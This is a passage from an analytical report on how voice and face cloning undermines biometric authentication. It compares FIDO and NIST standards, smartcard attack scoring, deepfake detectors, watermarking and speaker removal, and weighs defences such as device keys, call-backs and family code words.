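A 2018 working draft of the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* placed all voice synthesis at Level C, including synthesisers that copy a voice from a recording. Version 4.1 describes these synthesisers in almost the same words but places them at Level B. The Level C rating was reasonable in 2018, when even Jia and colleagues' cloned voices did not pass for the real speakers.

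| | 2018 draft | Version 4.0 (2024) | Version 4.1 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice synthesis in the summary table | Level C | Level C | Level C, "sophisticated" only |
| Recordings needed, in the summary table | Several | Several | Long and high-quality |
| Readily available synthesisers, in the longer description | No separate entry | Level B | Level B |
| Face animated from one photo with a cheap tool | No entry | Level A | Level A |

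In the FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024), the longer description had changed but the summary table had not, so the two contradicted each other. FIDO added the word "sophisticated" to the table in January 2025, in what it called an editorial update. This removed the direct contradiction but left readily available synthesisers out of the table. Version 4.1 appears to be the latest.

The description of Level C also doesn't fully fit newer tools such as Microsoft's VALL-E, which need only short recordings, mainly because they are trained on many people's speech. It describes sophisticated synthesisers as learning from "a large population" before being tuned to one person, and as needing long recordings to build accurate models. A tool like VALL-E, if readily available, would match Level B because it needs so little speech and partly match Level C because of its training.

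For faces, the FIDO Alliance went further in August 2023, when it added deepfake videos to Levels A and B. The amount of data needed from the victim separates the two levels. An attack is at Level A if a cheap, readily available tool can animate a face from a single photograph, and at Level B if the tool needs several photographs or frames from a video.

The summary table does not reflect this change either, and still lists a video of a moving, blinking face only at Level B. The mismatch is reversed for human mimicry of a voice, which is at Level B in the table and Level C in the longer description.

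Even at Level B, a laboratory might not test voice clones. FIDO's staff approve the laboratory's choice of attacks, and four of the eight Level B attacks must suit the product's technology, but the rule does not mention synthesisers. A certificate alone therefore does not show that a voice product resists cloning. Wang and colleagues' 30% success rate against WeChat would mean 45 acceptances in 150 trials, about twice the limit for the lower grade.

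The tests also leave out attacks that feed a fake directly into the software. For products that verify faces remotely, FIDO requires the vendor to document its protection against such attacks and the laboratory to check the documents. FIDO has suggested that future versions might include practical tests.

### Rating a clone made from one utterance

We can apply the four factors in the FIDO Alliance's levels to Wang and colleagues' one-utterance attack.

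| Factor | Level A | Level C | Cloning from one utterance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day | More than a week | Under a day, as the model needs no training on the victim |
| Expertise | Layman | Expert | Layman, as the attacker made no adjustments by hand |
| Equipment | Standard | Specialised or bespoke | Standard, with public software or an online service |
| Access to the voice | Immediate or easy | Difficult | Easy, if the victim has clear speech online |

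The attack fits FIDO's description of Level A on all four factors, though this is an interpretation of the definitions, not a rating FIDO has given. FIDO itself lists readily available synthesisers that use short recordings at Level B.

An evaluator could defend Level B on two grounds. First, installing open-source software may take more than a layman's skill, although commercial cloning services avoid that step. Second, FIDO's table lists a "high quality recording" under Level B, while any "recording of voice" is enough for Level A. Recording quality matters because background noise greatly reduced Wang and colleagues' success rate.

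If someone's speech is available only from a noisy restaurant, a usable recording is moderately hard to get, and that alone raises the attack to Level B. The same tool would therefore be a Level A attack on a podcaster but a Level B attack on someone who avoids being recorded. FIDO assigns one level to each method, so it has to assume a typical victim.

Level A still seems the better rating for voice if FIDO wants to be consistent. It already places animated faces at Level A because a single photograph is easy to copy from social media, where a short clip of someone speaking is often available too.

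A rating that is too high matters less in FIDO's main use, because a biometric component in a FIDO login device has to compare the sample on the device itself. An attacker with a perfect clone of someone's voice would also need that person's phone or security key. A bank that checks voices over the telephone doesn't have this protection, so its designers should be more careful about borrowing FIDO's levels.

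### NIST treats biometrics as public

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, written mainly for US government bodies, take the opposite approach. The volume on authentication, SP 800-63B-4 (July 2025), forbids voice comparison and allows other biometrics only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key that holds a secret. The organisation must also offer every user an alternative that does not rely on biometrics.

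NIST says that biometric characteristics "do not constitute secrets". Anyone can photograph a face, and people leave fingerprints on the things they touch. NIST therefore doesn't need to estimate how many photographs or recordings of a person are circulating. In the passage that bans the use of voice, NIST doesn't explain why it treats voice more strictly than faces or fingerprints.

Another of NIST's reasons is that vendors measure accuracy by the false match rate, which doesn't account for deliberate impersonation. This rate is the share of comparisons in which a system mistakes one person for another, and NIST requires it to be one in 10,000 or better. NIST separately recommends that fewer than 7% of attacks with fakes succeed, and requires face recognition systems to include some means of detecting fakes.

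The difference between those two rates matters when an attacker can try repeatedly. A system with good enough detection of fakes may allow ten failures in a row before it imposes a delay, and 100 before it turns off biometric login. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the results are:

- Someone who uses their own face, with a one in 10,000 chance per attempt, gets in within 100 attempts about 1% of the time (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰).
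- Someone whose fake works 7% of the time gets in within ten attempts about 52% of the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰).

The second figure is probably too high, because failures tend to cluster by victim. But even a much lower figure would be a good reason to require a physical authenticator as well.

### What smartcard evaluators count

Many smartcard evaluations follow the Common Criteria, an international framework for assessing the security of products. Evaluators score an attack on each factor and add up the points, so a higher total means a harder attack. *Assessing Security Levels Functional Interoperability* (Mao, 2025) gives a worked example for an attack on a hardware security box, which is larger than a smartcard.

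| Factor | Finding the attack | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 2 |
| Expertise | 2 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | 2 | 2 |
| Access to samples | 2 | 4 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 14 |

The combined score of 28 corresponds to "moderate resistance". Because the score is a sum, a mistake about one factor usually shifts it by a few points. Under FIDO's rule, the same mistake could move an attack straight from Level A to Level C. Scoring the two phases separately also shows how much work an attacker could avoid by using a published method.

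Smartcard evaluators also count a factor that directly concerns training data. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, includes a section on "open samples" and samples with known secrets, which are copies of the device whose keys the attacker knows or can choose. These copies provide the labelled traces for a profiled attack.

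The points for this factor can be substantial. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a set of slides from an industry standards body, compares several rating schemes. One scores open samples from 0, if the attack doesn't need them, to 9, if they are "critical". The highest score for equipment in any of the schemes is also 9, for an attack that needs several pieces of bespoke equipment. The slides put the price of bespoke equipment at over €200,000.

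This factor measures how hard it is to get a suitable copy of the device, not how hard it is to get labelled data from the victim. A suitable copy is easy to get when the target is a chip that anyone can buy and program, but not when the target is the iPhone's built-in keys.

Few-shot methods change the rating less than we might expect. An attacker who can train on fewer labelled traces may save time but still needs an open sample, so the points for open samples should stay the same.

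Wu and colleagues' method has a larger effect because it needs no copy. It would score zero for open samples, but the attacker would have to record tens of thousands of traces from the target. An evaluator who assumed that every learning-based attack needs a copy could therefore rate a chip as more secure than it is. Evaluators need to score both approaches, because an attacker will choose whichever is easier.

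Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has written a guideline specifically on machine-learning attacks. The BSI's *Side-Channel Resistance* lists it among the agency's documents for evaluating and certifying products, alongside guides for two older families of ciphers. The BSI says the new guideline will also be a basis for evaluating implementations.

The BSI considers it fundamental to know the strongest attack methods. It accepts that a chip will leak some information, but a designer can reduce the leak until an attacker would need very expensive equipment and a great deal of measurement data. A laboratory can test this data requirement by recording traces from the chip and counting how many an attack needs. A voice check that relies on recordings of a bank's customers being scarce is much harder to evaluate, because no laboratory can count how many are in circulation.

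### The case for keeping graded levels

NIST's ban on voice comparison is simple and will not become outdated if cloning improves. But unlike graded levels, a ban doesn't reward vendors for building a better voice checker or help buyers choose between two face recognition products.

They also keep testing affordable. A FIDO certification already involves up to 2,100 trials with fakes, and adding silicone masks and other expensive Level C attacks would raise the cost further. If certification required resistance to every known attack, perhaps no product would qualify, and buyers would have less information. In a presentation on FIDO's work, Schuckers (2025) names the lack of certified biometric products as a challenge and describes the detection of fakes as "still not a solved problem".

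The FIDO Alliance has done more to revise its levels than the summary table suggests. It expects ratings to change as knowledge of an attack spreads, and it has lowered the level for common voice synthesisers. It has also tightened the pass marks. Under its 2018 draft, a product could pass if most kinds of attack succeeded less than 20% of the time, even if one kind at each level succeeded almost half the time. Under version 4.1, no kind of attack may succeed more than 15% of the time.

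A graded test also need not assume that the victim's data is scarce. iBeta's *Yuanli Technology PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2026) describes the testing laboratory's evaluation of a Chinese company's face-recognition app. The volunteers were willing to supply any photographs and videos the testers needed, including high-quality ones. The test was classed as the first of three levels because the testers used simple, readily available methods and spent at most eight hours on each kind of fake.

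This approach overstates the danger to people who have few photographs online. That is the safer mistake for a product that millions of people will use, because many of them will have posted many photographs. FIDO could do the same by rating attacks on time, expertise and equipment, but not on access to the biometric characteristic.

### What a threat model should state instead

A designer who assumes that victim data is hard to get should state which data the attack needs, how much, from whom, and when someone last tested the assumption. A claim like "Voice cloning requires extensive recordings" is too vague to check. The table gives these details for the one-utterance attack on a bank and the chip attack in *TripletPower*.

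| | Voice check in a bank's app | Key in an unprotected 8-bit chip |
|---|---|---|
| Data from the target | One clean utterance of under 15 seconds | 122 power traces |
| Data from elsewhere | A model trained on other people's speech | 1,000 labelled traces from a copy of the chip |
| Result | 69.45% of accounts within three attempts | One byte of the key |
| Tested on | 18 students | A second chip with a different key |
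| Published | 2025 | 2023 |

The amounts of data from the copy and from the target have to appear together, because the chip attack needs many more traces from the target when it has fewer labelled traces from the copy. A designer who writes that cloning "needs 15 seconds" should also state how often it worked, since shorter samples also work, but less often.

These figures show how much data researchers needed, and an attacker may need less. For voice cloning, a designer should assume that the attacker already has enough of the victim's speech, unless they have a specific reason not to. Limiting how many traces an attacker can record from a chip can still be a useful part of its defence.

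The date needs a follow-up, such as a fixed time for the next review or an agreement to retest when a better public model appears. Other organisations could copy a procedure from NIST, which observes that authenticators usually become weaker as threats develop and labels some of them "restricted". At present the only restricted method is sending login codes over the telephone network. An organisation that uses a restricted method has to assess the risk, tell users about it, offer them an alternative and prepare a plan for replacing the method if it stops being acceptable. A bank that wants to keep its voice check could write such a plan now.

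## Which defences work when the attacker needs little data?

A bank that replaces its voice check needs a defence that works even when the attacker already has a clean recording of the customer. Several popular defences don't meet that requirement. Posting less audio helps only while recordings are scarce. Detectors and watermarks don't depend on scarce recordings, but they have to separate real speech from fake while the tools for making fakes keep changing. Companies that supply cloning models can refuse to copy certain voices, but only in the models they control. Device keys, call-backs and protected chips don't depend on limiting recordings, detecting fakes or suppliers' cooperation, though each has drawbacks and leaves some attacks open.

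### Keeping recordings scarce

Taking some recordings offline does little to protect a person from voice cloning, because one short video leaves them nearly as exposed as many would. Deleting every recording would help, but friends, employers and event organisers may have posted some of them. People who speak in public for a living, such as teachers and salespeople, can't realistically remove them all.

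Posting less works better against attacks that link anonymous writing to a person, because each extra post gives the attacker more evidence, as in Lermen and colleagues' tests on Reddit.

Protective noise is meant to let people publish recordings that can't be used to clone their voices. Software makes changes that listeners hardly notice but that alter the embedding a cloning model computes from the recording, so that the clone sounds like someone else. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *De-AntiFake*, tested three such protections with six cloning systems and concluded that the protections may give users a false sense of security. Speakers also have to add the noise before publishing, so it can't protect recordings already in circulation. And an attacker can keep a protected file until a new cloning model appears, on which the designers could not have tested the noise.

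### Detecting synthetic speech

Detectors of synthetic speech perform very well on established tests. The Amphion Team's *Teffic-Audio* (2026), trained on recordings from many sources, had an equal error rate of 1.454% across 14 public test sets.

In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight published detectors on speech from ten newer generators. The best detector had an equal error rate of 28.98%. Four of the eight had rates of 47% or more, close to the 50% expected from guessing. (The paper's text says five, but its table shows four.) On speech from one system that converts one person's speech into another's voice, every detector had an equal error rate of at least 41%. Converted speech keeps much of the original recording's natural rhythm, which may explain why it is hard to detect even though Wang and colleagues found that such systems imitate their targets less well.

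Compressing the synthetic recordings with ordinary MP3 raised the best detector's error rate from 26.7% to 48.4%, while adding noise to them lowered it to 17.4%. Sharma and Wang altered only the synthetic recordings, so in the noise test the detector may have been picking up the noise itself.

They did not test *Teffic-Audio*, which might have done better than the eight they chose. But low error rates on older test sets are weak evidence about new generators. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, calls unseen generation methods the hardest problem in the field. King also describes how flaws in test data have inflated results. In one widely used collection, the genuine recordings began and ended with longer silences than the fakes, so a detector could score well by measuring silence. Many current detectors look for traces left by neural codecs, programs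 that compress speech and rebuild it. If phone and video services adopt these codecs for ordinary calls, genuine speech will carry the same traces.

Training a detector on a new generator's output helps, but not enough to make the detector dependable. In *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026) calculated upper limits on how often one detector would accept a generator's speech as genuine. Training the detector on some of that generator's output lowered the limit from 33% to 20% for the commercial service ElevenLabs and from 52% to 27% for the open system CosyVoice.

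These limits are not measured error rates and may be far too pessimistic. Let Z be the probability, according to the detector, that a fake clip is genuine. The detector accepts the clip if Z is above ½. For any positive number t,

P(Z > ½) ≤ average of e^(t(Z − ½))

The researchers estimated the right-hand side from many generated clips and chose the t that made it smallest. A fake with a score of 0.49 is correctly rejected, yet it raises the average almost as much as one with a score of 0.51. A safety factor in the calculation also doubled the ElevenLabs figures but raised the CosyVoice figures by only about a tenth. The figures therefore don't show which generator is harder to detect.

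### The cost to genuine callers

An equal error rate can be a poor guide to how a detector would perform on real customers, because researchers calculate it by picking the threshold after seeing which recordings are fake, while a bank has to fix its threshold in advance.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, tested a well-known detector on the benchmark it was built for and on a collection of real and fake speech from the internet. Its equal error rate was 0.21% on the benchmark and 11.2% on the internet speech. At the benchmark's threshold, the detector accepted only 0.3% of the internet fakes but rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech, so a bank that used it this way would turn away most of its customers while stopping nearly every clone.

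Adjusting the threshold without knowing which recordings are fake proved risky. One method treats the quarter of recordings with the highest scores as genuine and the quarter with the lowest as fake, then recalibrates. On the internet collection, this cut the share of genuine speech rejected to 47.3%. On another collection, in which 96% of the recordings were fake, the recalibrated detector accepted every fake. A bank doesn't know what share of its calls are fake, and that share could change suddenly if criminals began a campaign.

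When fake calls are rare, even a very good detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose ten of a bank's 10,000 daily calls are fake, and a detector misclassifies 1.454% of both fake and genuine calls. It would catch nearly all ten fakes but also flag about 145 genuine customers. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a further check, but not if it ends the call.

### Detecting fake video

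Video detectors have the same weakness. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on clips of a single person speaking, made by seven recent video generators. All nine were trained on a collection of manipulated faces published in 2019. The two that did best on a newer set of face swaps and animated faces had AUCs of 0.943 and 0.923 on that set, but only 0.498 and 0.631 on the clips from the video generators. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The best of the nine on those clips reached 0.697.

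Old training data caused much of this failure. Retraining the best detector on clips from one newer generator raised its AUC to at least 0.931 on three of the four commercial generators, none of which it had trained on. Its AUC on the fourth stayed at about 0.70. Retraining on a second generator instead barely changed the average AUC, and retraining on a third lowered it. A company updating its detector can't tell beforehand which generator's clips will help.

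People did no better. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips and recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real videos. One generator worked from a single frame of a real video, and the volunteers were almost completely unable to tell its clips from real ones. They labelled 25.2% of its clips as fake, compared with 24.0% of real videos. Several detectors identified this generator's clips relatively easily, so software can pick up traces that people don't see.

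These generators create the whole scene, whereas the live attacks in Firc and colleagues' study replaced a face on camera. The results are therefore of little use for assessing checks that require random gestures. They are more relevant to detectors that classify finished videos, and other evidence on those detectors is similar. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* collected fakes shared on social media. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC on this material, leaving them close to chance, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

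### Why a watermark needs a cooperative generator

In watermarking, the company running a speech generator adds a faint pattern to everything the generator produces, and a matching detector tests for that pattern instead of looking for traces it left by accident.

Watermarking synthetic speech can work extremely well. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) reports p-values, which give the probability that unmarked audio would match the watermark's pattern as closely by chance. For one generator, the typical p-value was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ with the watermark and 0.50 without it. We would also expect 0.50 from a recording of a person, so the test does not identify synthetic speech that lacks the watermark.

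A watermark can prove that speech is synthetic, but an unmarked recording isn't necessarily real, because it may come from a generator that adds no mark or may have lost its mark. King describes watermarking as something a "good actor" does, and the watermark detector in the one-utterance study was useless unless such an actor had marked the speech.

A watermark can be lost even when no attacker tries to remove it. Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, note that earlier watermarks fail after neural codecs and noise reduction have processed the audio, which is routine in storage and transmission. Their own design survives this processing much better. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) reports that survival depends heavily on which codecs the designers trained the watermark to withstand. Designers can make watermarks more durable, but this doesn't help with audio that was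 never watermarked.

European law now requires companies that provide AI generators to mark synthetic audio, images and video in a form that machines can read. The requirement took effect on 2 August, and the European Commission has introduced a voluntary code to help companies meet it (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that systems already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply, and complains that most people who receive marked content have no access to a detector. The law should make fakes from mainstream services easier to trace, but a criminal who runs an open model at home is unlikely to comply.

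### Removing one voice from a model

Most commercial voice-cloning services check for consent only by asking the customer to tick a box. A provider could instead alter the model so that it no longer imitates particular people. Deleting those people's recordings from the training data is not enough, because a modern system can clone voices it was never trained on.

Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, retrained an open voice-cloning model so that a sample from a blocked person would produce someone else's voice. They measured how well this separated blocked from permitted speakers using AUC, which here is the probability that a permitted speaker's clone resembles its sample more closely than a blocked speaker's clone resembles its own. The best retrained models scored 0.95 with one person blocked, 0.77 with 15 and 0.64 with 100, where 0.5 would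 mean that blocking had no effect.

Blocking gets harder because voices overlap, so moving a clone away from one blocked person can bring it closer to another. With 100 people blocked, the version that separated speakers best also made poorer copies of permitted people. A provider might want to protect thousands or millions of people. It would also need recordings of everyone on the list, so people would have to hand over voice samples to stop others from cloning their voices.

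A provider can avoid retraining by filtering the samples that users upload. The simple filter in this study mistook nearly everyone for a blocked person. Given perfect speaker identification, filtering worked about as well for 100 people as for one, with an AUC of about 0.9. But a filter works only while the provider runs the model on its own servers, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

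Openly released models also limit what retraining can achieve. A provider can change its next release, but not the copies already downloaded or the models that others have published. King notes that Meta withheld its Voicebox speech model because of the risk of misuse, but that plenty of other open-source code was already available. Speaker removal makes most sense for a few people at high risk, on services that many casual users rely on.

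### Defences that don't rely on scarcity

The table lists defences that work just as well when recordings of the victim are plentiful.

| Defence | Attack it stops | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key bound to a device | Fake voice or face sent to a login system; stolen password | A suitable device, and a plan for losing it | Weak recovery procedures; customers talked into approving a payment |
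| Call-back on a known number | Imitation of a relative, colleague or bank | A few minutes, and someone has to answer | SIM swaps; victims kept on the line |
| Agreed family word | Imitation of a relative | Everyone has to remember it | Panic; a word that the caller has already learned |
| Random password filled in by a manager | Inferring that password from typing | Setting up and trusting the manager | The manager's own password; everything else the person types |
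| Masking in a chip | Power and electromagnetic attacks that use few traces | A slower or larger chip | Attackers who can record many traces |
| Constant-time code | Timing attacks | Careful programming and some speed | Power and electromagnetic leaks |
| Padding of traffic | Recognising websites from traffic patterns | Extra data and delay | Patterns that lighter padding leaves behind |

### Device keys, call-backs and family words

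A device-bound key lets a bank identify a customer by a device they hold instead of by their voice. When the customer registers, their phone or security key creates two linked keys. The device keeps the private key and sends the public one to the bank. At each login, the bank sends a new random number, and the device signs it with the private key. The bank can use the public key to check the signature but not to create one. An attacker with a perfect clone of the customer's voice can't sign the number without the private key, and a recording of an earlier login is useless because the number changes each time.

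A face or fingerprint often unlocks the private key stored on a device, but a fake one is useless without that device. The attacker therefore has to steal a device from each victim, which restores a per-victim obstacle that pretrained models had removed.

Account recovery is often the weak point. If a customer who loses their phone can register a new one by passing a voice check, the account is only as safe as that check. The bank could require a second key registered in advance or a visit to a branch, but both are less convenient for honest customers who lose a phone.

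Call-backs protect people the way keys protect login systems. Someone who gets an alarming call hangs up and dials a number they already had for the person the caller claimed to be. However good the imitation is, the attacker would also have to control that person's phone line. But advice to call back does little to help someone if the caller keeps them busy and frightened, as happened to Deborah Del Mastro for five hours.

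An organisation can require call-backs, so that they don't depend on anyone becoming suspicious. If Arup had required a call to a number on file before any large payment, its finance worker would not have had to judge whether the video was real.

A secret family word costs nothing and needs no technology. It works because a cloning model can reproduce a voice but not a secret the speaker has never said in a recording. However, a grandparent may forget the word or feel cruel asking a crying child for it, and a frightened parent may say it before the caller does. Once someone has used the word on a call with a stranger, the family needs a new one.

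### Typing, chips and traffic

Zhuang and colleagues showed that keystroke inference can work even on a random password if the person types it. A password manager that fills in the password removes the keystrokes, so there is no sound or hand movement to record. The user may still type a master password to open the manager, but unlocking it with a device key avoids this. Emails and messages remain exposed, and the simplest way to protect them during a call is to mute the microphone while typing.

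Masking protects a chip by splitting each secret value into random shares. For a secret bit s, the chip picks a random bit r and computes with r and s ⊕ r, where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Each share on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so a leak from one share reveals nothing about the secret. The attacker has to combine leaks from both shares, which compounds the noise in the two measurements.

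In the standard theoretical model, each additional masking share multiplies the number of traces an attacker needs by roughly the variance of the noise relative to the signal. If that variance is 10, going from one share to three means the attacker needs about 100 times as many traces. If it is close to 1, extra shares add little, so masking works best on a chip that is already noisy. The shares must also leak separately, which is hard to guarantee in a real circuit. Masking did not stop Google's GPAM system from recovering signing keys.

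Masking relies on the attacker needing a certain number of traces, but a laboratory can measure that number. The designer can then make the chip change its key before an attacker could record that many.

Constant-time code removes a different leak, in which a program's running time depends on a secret. If a program checks a six-digit PIN one digit at a time and stops at the first error, a longer delay means more digits were right. An attacker who could measure the delay precisely and make unlimited attempts would need at most 60 tries instead of a million. Checking every digit before answering removes the difference in timing. More generally, programmers have to prevent secrets from affecting which instructions the chip runs or which part of memory it reads, and check that the compiler has not reintroduced a shortcut.

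Padding adds dummy data so that different web pages look alike to someone watching the connection. Suppose a site has three pages of 0.5, 1 and 3 megabytes. Padding them all to 3 megabytes doubles the data sent for one visit to each, from 4.5 to 9 megabytes. Padding only the smallest page, to 1 megabyte, adds 11%, but an observer can still recognise the largest. Full protection would also have to disguise the timing and order of packets, which slows browsing.

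Tests of lower-overhead padding have to assume that the attacker knows about it and has retrained on padded traffic. The fixed-rule defence for AI chips lost some of its effect when researchers tested it this way. Few-shot methods reduce the data needed for retraining, so results against an attacker who hasn't adapted are even less trustworthy than before.

### People who depend on voice and face checks

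Stronger defences can exclude some customers. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* describes voice authentication as unintrusive, inexpensive and easy to set up, since it needs only a microphone. A customer with poor eyesight, unsteady hands or a failing memory may be able to speak on the phone but not manage an app, a password and a security key. Removing the voice check could make that customer rely on a relative, who might misuse the password.

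Device keys address part of this objection, because looking at a phone or touching a sensor can be as easy as speaking, and the key protects against remote fakes. Customers who have only a landline can't use them, but the bank can call these customers back on the number it has on file before making an unusual payment, and they only have to answer.

Voice checks are also less accessible than they seem. Zhou and Wang's detector rejected most genuine speech outside familiar test conditions, which would most harm customers who have no other way to get access. King points out that voice cloning provides personal synthetic voices for people who are about to lose their own. Even a perfect detector would label these customers' speech as fake.

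The low price of a voice check doesn't include losses from the fraud it misses or the staff time spent on customers it wrongly rejects. The bank keeps the savings, but a customer may bear part of the fraud losses.

The objection is strongest where the replacement would be worse. A bank that drops its voice check and goes back to asking for a mother's maiden name may make its customers less safe, since a relative or a data broker can supply the answer and the attacker needs no recording of the customer's voice. Until it has something better, the bank could keep the voice check for low-risk requests, such as hearing a balance, and require a call-back or a branch visit before sending money to a new account.
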